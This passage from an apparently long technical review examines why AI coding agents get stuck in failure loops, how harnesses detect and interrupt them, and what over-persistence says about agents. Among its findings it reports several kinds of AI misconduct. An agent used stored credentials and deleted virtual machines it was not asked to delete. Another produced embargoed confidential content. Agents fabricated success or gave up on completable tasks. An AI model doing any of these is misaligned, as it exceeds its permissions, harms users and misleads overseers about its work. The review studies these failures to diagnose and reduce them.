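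*Wink* doesn't establish why agents ignored corrections. A correction can fail for the same reasons as any other instruction in a prompt. Some corrections may also have been wrong, in which case the agent was right to ignore them. The researchers required only 80% of a classifier's flags to be correct.

### Using a rule to decide when to call the judge

*TokenEconomizer*, an October 2026 study from Microsoft and Berkeley, shows that repeated errors alone are a poor reason to stop a run. The study gave each failure a signature, which was the first line of the error with numbers and file paths removed. In 60 runs of Claude Code, nine of the ten failed runs repeated a signature, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. A rule that ended every run at its first repeated signature would have stopped 45 runs, and four out of five of those would have succeeded.

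The system therefore uses rules only to decide when to consult a second model, called the trace judge:

1. After each tool call, a program looks for repeated failures, many errors close together, or an unusually long run. The threshold for length is 1.25 times the 90th percentile of successful runs in the same repository. If 90% of them took 24 turns or fewer, it is 30 turns.
2. If a rule triggers, the judge receives a digest of the agent's last 24 actions. The digest lists commands, edited files and error signatures, with counts of edits, errors and test runs. It leaves out the task description and the contents of files.
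3. The judge decides whether the agent is stuck and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. If it sees progress or is unsure, the run continues, and after a verdict of progress, the system waits longer before asking again.
4. If the judge is at least 0.7 confident that the agent is stuck, the harness restarts it with its edits still in place. The new prompt describes the repeated pattern and suggests something different to try.
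5. If the judge finds the agent stuck again, the run ends.

Whatever the judge decides, the run ends at 2.5 times the length threshold if the agent has also made many edits, received at least six errors and repeated at least a fifth of its failures.

The researchers tested this failure-loop guard by itself on 277 tasks from SWE-bench, running each task three times. With Claude Sonnet 5, it reduced the cost by 7.1%, and the share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2%. With Opus 4.8, it reduced the cost by 5.4%, but the share solved fell from 74.0% to 72.6%. Both cost figures include the judge's own tokens. Each change in success amounts to about four tasks out of 277, and the two point in opposite directions, so the guard saved a little money without a clear effect on success. (The study's headline savings of 18.4% to 30.9% also include two unrelated measures, removing unused tools and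 giving the agent facts about the repository.)

The savings are small partly because the guard rarely acted. It restarted the agent on about one task in ten and ended fewer than one run in 20. In one run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, the agent had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the restart, it ran the tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 in a run without the guard.

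To copy this design, a team needs to know which earlier runs succeeded, because the length threshold depends on them. The benchmark supplied that information here. In ordinary work, a team might count a run as successful if someone later merged its changes.

### One run through both kinds of detector

Suppose an agent has to fix a test that expects an invoice total of 100.00 but gets 60.00. The test loads a built copy of the code, so edits to the source have no effect until the next build, but the agent doesn't know this.

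| Turns | What happens | Counting rule | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent starts a slow build | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2–6 | It checks the build five times and gets "running" each time | False alarm | Probably recognises that the agent is waiting |
| 7–14 | The build is done. The agent makes four different edits to totals.py and runs the test after each, but the total stays at 60.00 | Missed loop | Stuck |
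| 15 | After a correction, the agent runs the test against the source instead | Nothing | Nothing |
| 16–21 | Three more edits bring the total to 96.00, 99.60 and 99.99 | Correctly silent | Possible false alarm |

OpenHands' rule triggers on the fourth status check if the agent gives the same reasoning each time, even though the agent is only waiting. It misses a real loop in which four edits to one file all lead to the same failure, because no two edits are identical. A second model can recognise that loop.

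The last row shows how a second model can also misjudge a run. The agent is now only one cent away from the right total. But if the summary contains signatures with the numbers removed, like those in *TokenEconomizer*, all three failures look the same as the earlier ones. A harness that ends the run at the second "stuck" verdict might stop the agent just before it succeeds. Removing line numbers and timings makes sense, but the second model should also receive the last few test results in full.

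OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a detector that counts differently. It is off by default, and it keeps counting a repeated call even if the agent uses other tools in between. If the test has its own tool, this rule could catch the loop in turns 7–14. But the detector compares only the inputs to a tool, not its results, so it would apparently keep counting even while the total improved. Developers can exempt a particular call, such as a build check, or tell the detector to ignore an input that always changes, such as a timestamp.

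### Which intervention to try first

No study compares all the interventions, so the order below is a judgement based on each one's cost and risks.

| Intervention | Main cost | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A few lines of text | The agent ignores it | Small average gains in *Wink*'s live experiment |
| New diagnosis | One or two model calls | The agent abandons a fix that was nearly right | *TokenEconomizer*, but only combined with a restart |
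| Fresh context | Reading the code again | The agent loses what it had learned | Better results in Wang, Lyu and colleagues' test when the new run could use the old edits |
| Different model | A higher price and an uncached history | The new model follows the same wrong reasoning | No measurement of switching during a run |
| Return to the user | A person's time | The work waits, perhaps all night | More blocked tasks handed over in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' tests |
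| Termination | The unfinished work | The run would have succeeded | Lower cost but mixed results in *TokenEconomizer*, combined with restarts |

A specific reminder, such as "Use the file contents you already have", works better than "stop looping" because it gives the agent something to do. If one or two reminders fail, it makes sense to try a different intervention, since agents at Meta recovered less often from loops that needed several corrections.

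To get a new diagnosis, *TokenEconomizer* has a model write two to four sentences that describe the repeated pattern and propose a different file, cause or check. The model is prompted not to tell the agent to give up. In the invoice example, a good message would be that four edits left the total unchanged and that the agent could check which copy of the file the test loads.

OpenRouter lets a developer run one turn on a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one. It gives no results for this, but a benefit is plausible because Olausson, Inala and colleagues found that models repaired code better with feedback from a stronger model. Switching early, while the history is short, is cheaper because a different model normally can't use the first model's cache, so the developer pays full price for the whole history.

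The order shouldn't apply to every problem. An agent that needs access only the user can grant should ask the user immediately. If an agent is about to delete data or use credentials it wasn't given, the harness should pause it before diagnosing the problem.

The last step has to work regardless of what the model does. OpenRouter warns that when a developer blocks a repeated call, the model can keep requesting it indefinitely unless the developer also sets a point at which the run stops.

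### What to tell the user

When an agent hands back unfinished work, the user needs to know what it tried, what state the code is in and what would let the work continue. If the agent in the invoice example had stopped at turn 14, a useful report might read:

> test_invoice_total still fails because the total is 60.00 instead of 100.00. I tried four edits to totals.py, changing the rounding, the tax rate, the order of discounts and the currency conversion. None of them changed the total, so the test may not be using this file, but I have not checked that. I saved the edits in attempts.patch and undid them, so the code is as it was when I started. I pushed nothing, and no background jobs are running. Should this test load totals.py from the source folder or the build folder? The setting is in a file I am not allowed to edit.

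In the second paragraph, the agent reports that none of the edits had any effect, which is more useful than a list of edits because it points to a likely cause. The agent also separates what it observed from what it suspects. The third paragraph matters most if the user wants to take over, since they could otherwise mistake half-finished edits for original code. That paragraph should also list anything the agent did that it can't undo, such as sending a message or changing a database.

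The last paragraph contains a question the user can answer in a few seconds. If the agent had written "I need help with this test" instead, the user would have had to repeat its investigation.

The harness should supply as much of the report as it can. It can attach the last test output, the current diff, the list of commands and the amount spent without relying on the agent's account, which may leave out obstacles. *TokenEconomizer*'s digest already collects several of these items for its judge. The agent only has to add what it thinks the results mean and what it needs. If a hard limit ends the run before the agent can write anything, the user still gets the harness's part of the report.

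## Judging what over-persistence shows about the agent

An agent fails to fix a test and then works on it for another 50 turns. One developer reading the log may conclude that the agent kept pursuing its goal despite repeated failures, and another that it couldn't tell it was making no progress. Both could be right, but the length of the run isn't enough to support either conclusion.

### Two arguments from the same run

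The argument that the agent is goal-directed goes like this:

1. An agent is goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour is organised around reaching an outcome and adapts when the route is blocked.
2. This agent met obstacles and kept pursuing the outcome.
3. If its behaviour had not been organised around the outcome, it would probably have stopped or turned to something else.
4. So the agent is goal-directed.

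The log shows only that the agent kept acting, which doesn't establish premise 2. Premise 3 is doubtful too, because a script that retries a download every minute also carries on through obstacles, and it keeps retrying even after someone deletes the file from the server.

The argument that the agent judges itself badly uses the same log:

1. An agent that could judge its progress would notice that an action had failed several times and that nothing relevant had changed.
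2. An agent that noticed this would stop, ask for help or try something else.
3. This agent repeated the action.
4. So the agent cannot judge its own progress.

Premise 2 is the weak point here, since an agent might recognise that it is stuck and continue anyway. The conclusion is also too broad, because one bad judgement in one run doesn't show that an agent generally lacks metacognition, the ability to judge its own progress, knowledge and chance of success.

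### Obedience and training

The agent may be following an instruction to persist. If the prompt forbids it to stop before the problem is solved, it has a reason to continue even if it judges success unlikely.

Training could have the same effect without any such instruction. Suppose an agent in training earns one point if the hidden tests pass and nothing otherwise, with no penalty for time. If another attempt has a 5% chance of success, continuing earns 0.05 points on average and stopping earns zero. On an impossible task, continuing and stopping both earn zero, so training doesn't favor stopping. The agent may then continue on impossible tasks because continuing was rewarded on others.

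These explanations can all be true of the same run. An agent could have learned in training to make tests pass, receive a prompt that tells it to persist, look for new ways to pass the test, and overestimate the chance that each will work. Changing any one of these factors might have shortened the run, so it is more useful to ask how much each contributes than to pick one.

### What each explanation predicts

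The table shows what we should expect if only one explanation were at work.

| Change | Goal-directedness | Poor judgement of progress | Obedience to the instruction | Training that rewarded only completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The persistence instruction is removed | Little change, because the task still names the outcome | Little change | The agent stops sooner | Little change |
| The usual route is blocked but another is open | The agent switches | The agent keeps trying the blocked route | Either, as long as it continues | The agent switches if switching paid in training |
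| The task is impossible | The agent tries several routes and stops if it sees that none can work | The agent continues and expects to succeed | The agent continues even if it expects to fail | The agent continues or claims success, even if it expects to fail |
| The agent sees its record of failures | It avoids the routes that failed | It improves only if it had lost track of them | It continues, perhaps differently | It continues, perhaps differently |

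Removing the instruction tests whether the agent persists out of obedience, but it can't separate the other three explanations. The impossible task is more informative if the experimenter also asks the agent to estimate its chance of success. An agent that expects to succeed has misjudged the task, but misjudgment doesn't explain why an agent would continue when it expects to fail.

An agent that pursued an outcome flexibly and judged its chances well would stop once it saw that a task was impossible. Endless work on an impossible task is therefore poor evidence that an agent is unusually goal-directed.

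Training is the hardest explanation to test from behaviour alone, because it could have produced any of the other patterns, including bad estimates. Testing it requires comparing models trained differently.

### Identical calls and inventive workarounds

Identical repeated calls are evidence that an agent isn't pursuing a goal flexibly. An agent that reads an unchanged file ten times isn't adapting to anything, and a goal-directed agent would at least have tried another file. The exceptions are the cases described earlier, such as checking a slow build or repeating a call because the harness dropped its result.

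Repeated actions may also reflect habit more than pursuit of a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) counted how often models measured a block before reporting its height. More measurements looked like diligence, but weaker models sometimes got stuck writing the same action over and over. The researchers warn that such a count can't distinguish habit from deliberate behaviour, and they reported medians so that a few stuck runs wouldn't distort the results.

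An inventive workaround fits goal-directedness better because the means change while the outcome stays the same. When GPT-5.6 Sol used stored credentials to keep a remote job running, as described earlier, it found another way to do what the user had asked. It also deleted three virtual machines that the user hadn't named, which fits less well because the action, though new, brought the requested deletion no closer.

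An agent that gets around an obstacle may still be working towards a narrower outcome than the user wanted, such as a passing test rather than working code. It may also be imitating, because some workarounds, such as trying `sudo` after a refused command, are very common in programming. A series of steps that depends on the details of the obstacle, and changes when those details change, is better evidence that the agent is pursuing an outcome.

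### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This separates effort from skill, so a weak model that does its best can score as highly as a strong one. In simplified notation, their measure is:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its skills. In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

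To estimate R*, the study tested each skill separately and simulated how well the model would do if it used those skills equally well in the larger task. It tested eight models in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once.

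Obstacles alone did not cause these models trouble. In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly when the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. A further test came closer to measuring persistence. A tower collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on the main measure.

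That result gives some support to the argument for goal-directedness, but not for the runs that matter most here. The tower could still be rebuilt, so trying again was reasonable. The researchers also excluded runs that hadn't finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which probably removed some of the worst failure loops. The experiment used a toy world of blocks and involved no reasoning models or code.

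The experiments also varied the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with the encouraging prompt, it fell well short of using its full skills. This is the closest these experiments come to adding or removing an instruction to persist, and it suggests that wording explains some of the behavior but not all of it. However, the test measured the height of a tower, not how long an agent continued after it should have stopped.

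*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent still behaved as if it had the same goal after its environment changed. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. They warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, which is a good reason not to treat a failed run as evidence that the agent had or lacked a goal.

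### Whether models can predict their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models predict their own success on real coding tasks. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

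Every model was overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

The estimates were somewhat informative. Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. But their confidence still rose on the failed tasks, and their estimates distinguished the two groups less well late in a run than at the start. An agent like this becomes more confident even when it has some evidence that it is failing.

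This affects when the agent stops, even if it reasons well from its estimates. In the earlier invented example, the agent should have stopped after five failures, when another $1.50 attempt had only a 6.1% chance of a success worth $20. If it had estimated that chance at 20%, it would have expected to gain $2.50 after costs and continued.

Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment. They offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the model's context, so it could see how often it had failed.

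The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline more contracts, accepting only about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models that improved did so mostly by becoming more cautious overall, and they didn't get much better at telling which tasks they could do.

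A record of failures can therefore help some models, but the result may not apply to an agent that keeps failing at one task. The failures in this experiment came from different tasks, and the model decided only whether to start a task, before it had done any work on it. The researchers also turned reasoning off, so reasoning models might respond differently.

Estimates of success can be even worse once the agent has finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Prompting the model to look for bugs in the work tended to produce the most accurate estimates. This supports having an agent (or a second model) look for reasons a fix might be wrong before deciding whether to continue.

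### What agents do when a task is impossible

Newer studies include tasks that no agent can complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had several agents solve ordinary tool-using tasks, noted which tools every successful run used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95% were impossible.

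Nine models had instructions to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if the tools were missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks and the worst model, a small Qwen, on 73.9%. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

These rates are a doubtful measure of over-persistence. The researchers also report how many impossible tasks each model "correctly completed", apparently by remembering the answer. For all nine models and all four task sources, that number equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop. Either every wrong continuation ended in a correct answer, which would contradict the reported costs of failing, or the table is mislabeled. When the researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, 91 consisted of a final answer without any of the required tool calls, which is a mistake but doesn't look like over-persistence.

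One result bears on metacognition. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks. When it only planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the rate was 2.6%. The researchers suggest that a planner has to list the tools it needs, which reveals when one is missing. If so, the model could already judge feasibility but didn't until its role required it. But a planner that refused too readily would also have a low rate, so the same comparison needs to be run on solvable tasks.

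In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents stop only when they should. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and refuse or ask a question in the other. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document. In the task it should refuse, the registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

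The tasks came in pairs, with one that a model should complete and one that it should refuse. The 17 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted correctly on 80.6% of the first kind and 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for getting both tasks in a pair right, at 59.5%. Completing one task made a model, if anything, slightly less likely to refuse the other, so being good at completing tasks evidently doesn't make a model better at stopping.

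In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the run. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent continued after a tool had given it that information. The agent may not have understood the information, so most of these cases could still be failures of judgement. But in one run, GPT-5.4 continued even though it had identified the problem. It read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

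### Recognising a blocker without stopping

In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (October 2026), Chen, Hayashi and colleagues measured separately whether an agent recognises a blocker and whether it acts on it. They altered command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench so that an agent could not complete them. One task asks for eleven lost records when only five ever existed. The agent had an approved way to abandon a task, so a lack of permission to stop could not explain why it kept going.

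GPT-5.5 identified the true blocker in 54 of 64 tasks (84.4%), but only 26 runs (40.6%) met the full standard, which required the agent to abandon the task itself, give the correct reason and not invent a result.

This is the best evidence here against premise 2 of the argument about poor judgement. An agent can identify what makes a task impossible and still fail to stop properly. But the gap of 44 percentage points exaggerates how often agents carried on, because a run also counted as a failure if the agent stopped for the wrong reason or fabricated a result. The researchers also used fixed rules to detect whether an agent had recognised the problem, so an agent that mentioned the missing records may not have concluded that the task was impossible.

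Chen, Hayashi and colleagues then changed only the model's harness, including its prompts and stopping behaviour. An automatic search tried different versions and kept the one that scored best. When the search used only blocked tasks, the share that met the full standard rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. The gap between recognising and acting can therefore be narrowed a great deal without retraining, which makes it less likely that the model has a fixed inability to stop. But the search had used these same tasks to choose the harness.

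The researchers tested transfer on new customer-service tasks, using a harness that another search had chosen in the same way. With this harness, the agent handled blocked tasks no better than before (8 of 32) and solved only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. A search that also counted feasible tasks avoided this loss. Each figure comes from one run per task, so small differences mean little.

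Here the selection process rewarded justified stops and gave no credit for completing work, and the resulting agent completed less. This is the reverse of the training explanation, in which rewarding only completion produces an agent that stops too rarely. The process searched for a harness and did not train a model, but the result makes that explanation more plausible.

Some evidence that rewards matter is more direct. Zhu and colleagues' small Qwen model, described earlier, made far smaller edits once its training penalised unnecessary ones, though the study tested edit size, not stopping. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models mainly improved at refusing, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting and got worse at refusing. Different training priorities could explain this, but so could many other differences between versions.

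### What "overthinking" measures

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning and too little on feedback from the environment, which is different from going on too long. The researchers ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, collected about 4,000 trajectories, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each one for overthinking from 0 to 10.

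Higher scores are worse, and a run scores high if the agent plans without acting, issues several actions without waiting for results, or ends the task without checking. An agent that keeps applying the same failed fix but waits for the error each time gets the best possible score, 0, even if it does this all night. The judge's prompt includes the line "Stuck in a loop is good." An agent that stops too early can get the worst score, 10.

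Higher scores went with fewer solved tasks. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6, although the researchers describe it as nearly three. More reasoning didn't always mean a higher score, since o1 scored 2.4 at high effort and 2.8 at low effort.

The study is still useful for judging an agent's character because it shows how much a score can depend on the setup. When o1 could call tools in its native format, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The researchers doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain. Even so, the harness accounted for part of the first score, so a developer would have been wrong to blame it all on o1's nature.

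### Why the same models also stop too early

An explanation of why models persist too long should also account for why the same models sometimes stop too early. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in AgentAbstain that did better at refusing (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), so it failed nearly a quarter of the tasks it should have completed. Some of those failures may have been due to a lack of skill. But Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes ends a long task by describing its next step instead of taking it, which a lack of skill can't explain.

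Overconfidence can explain both persisting too long and stopping too early. An agent that is too confident in its next attempt keeps going, and one that is too confident in its current patch submits it without enough checking. Strong goal-directedness and obedience to an instruction to keep going don't explain why an agent gives up on a solvable task. *Failure as a Process* reports that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, usually once the run was past recovery. Training that rewards apparent completion could also encourage this fabrication.

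Of the four explanations, overconfidence has the best support for coding agents, with evidence from hundreds of real repair tasks. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 often failed to stop properly even after it had identified the blocker. Goal-directedness describes runs with inventive workarounds reasonably well, but it poorly describes runs that repeat identical calls. The evidence about obedience and training is more indirect. For example, OpenAI suspects that instructions to persist make GPT-5.6 overstep more.

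### Observations that would separate the explanations

None of the studies above compares the four explanations in a single experiment. The simplest useful test would run the same coding agent with and without the persistence instruction on three kinds of task: those it can solve by the usual route, those that require a different one, and those it can't solve. The experimenters would need to record premature stops as well as wasted turns.

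They should also ask the agent to estimate its chance of success after every turn, as Barkan and colleagues did, and compare each estimate with what the agent does next. If agents mostly continue when they predict success, better estimates should help. If they continue even after estimating a 2% chance, the remedy has to change how they act on the estimate. Asking could make an agent more careful, so some runs should omit the question.

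In a separate test, researchers could show the agent a list of its failed attempts partway through a stuck run. In other stuck runs, the agent should receive neutral text of the same length, because any interruption might break a repetitive pattern. If only the list helped, the agent had probably lost track of its attempts or failed to use information from them.

Psychologists test for habit by making an outcome less valuable and seeing whether the subject still works for it. This test could also be adapted for coding agents. For example, an agent could discover during its run that the team has already removed the feature its failing test covers. If it kept repairing the feature, its behaviour would be tied to the test or to habit rather than to what the user needed. Stopping or asking would be better evidence that it was pursuing the user's goal flexibly than any number of retries.

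To test the effect of training, researchers would need two copies of one model that differ only in whether training rewarded them for stopping when it was justified. They could do this with an open model, but the result might not apply to commercial ones. All the evidence in this section might also not apply to the newest models, since none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or their successors.
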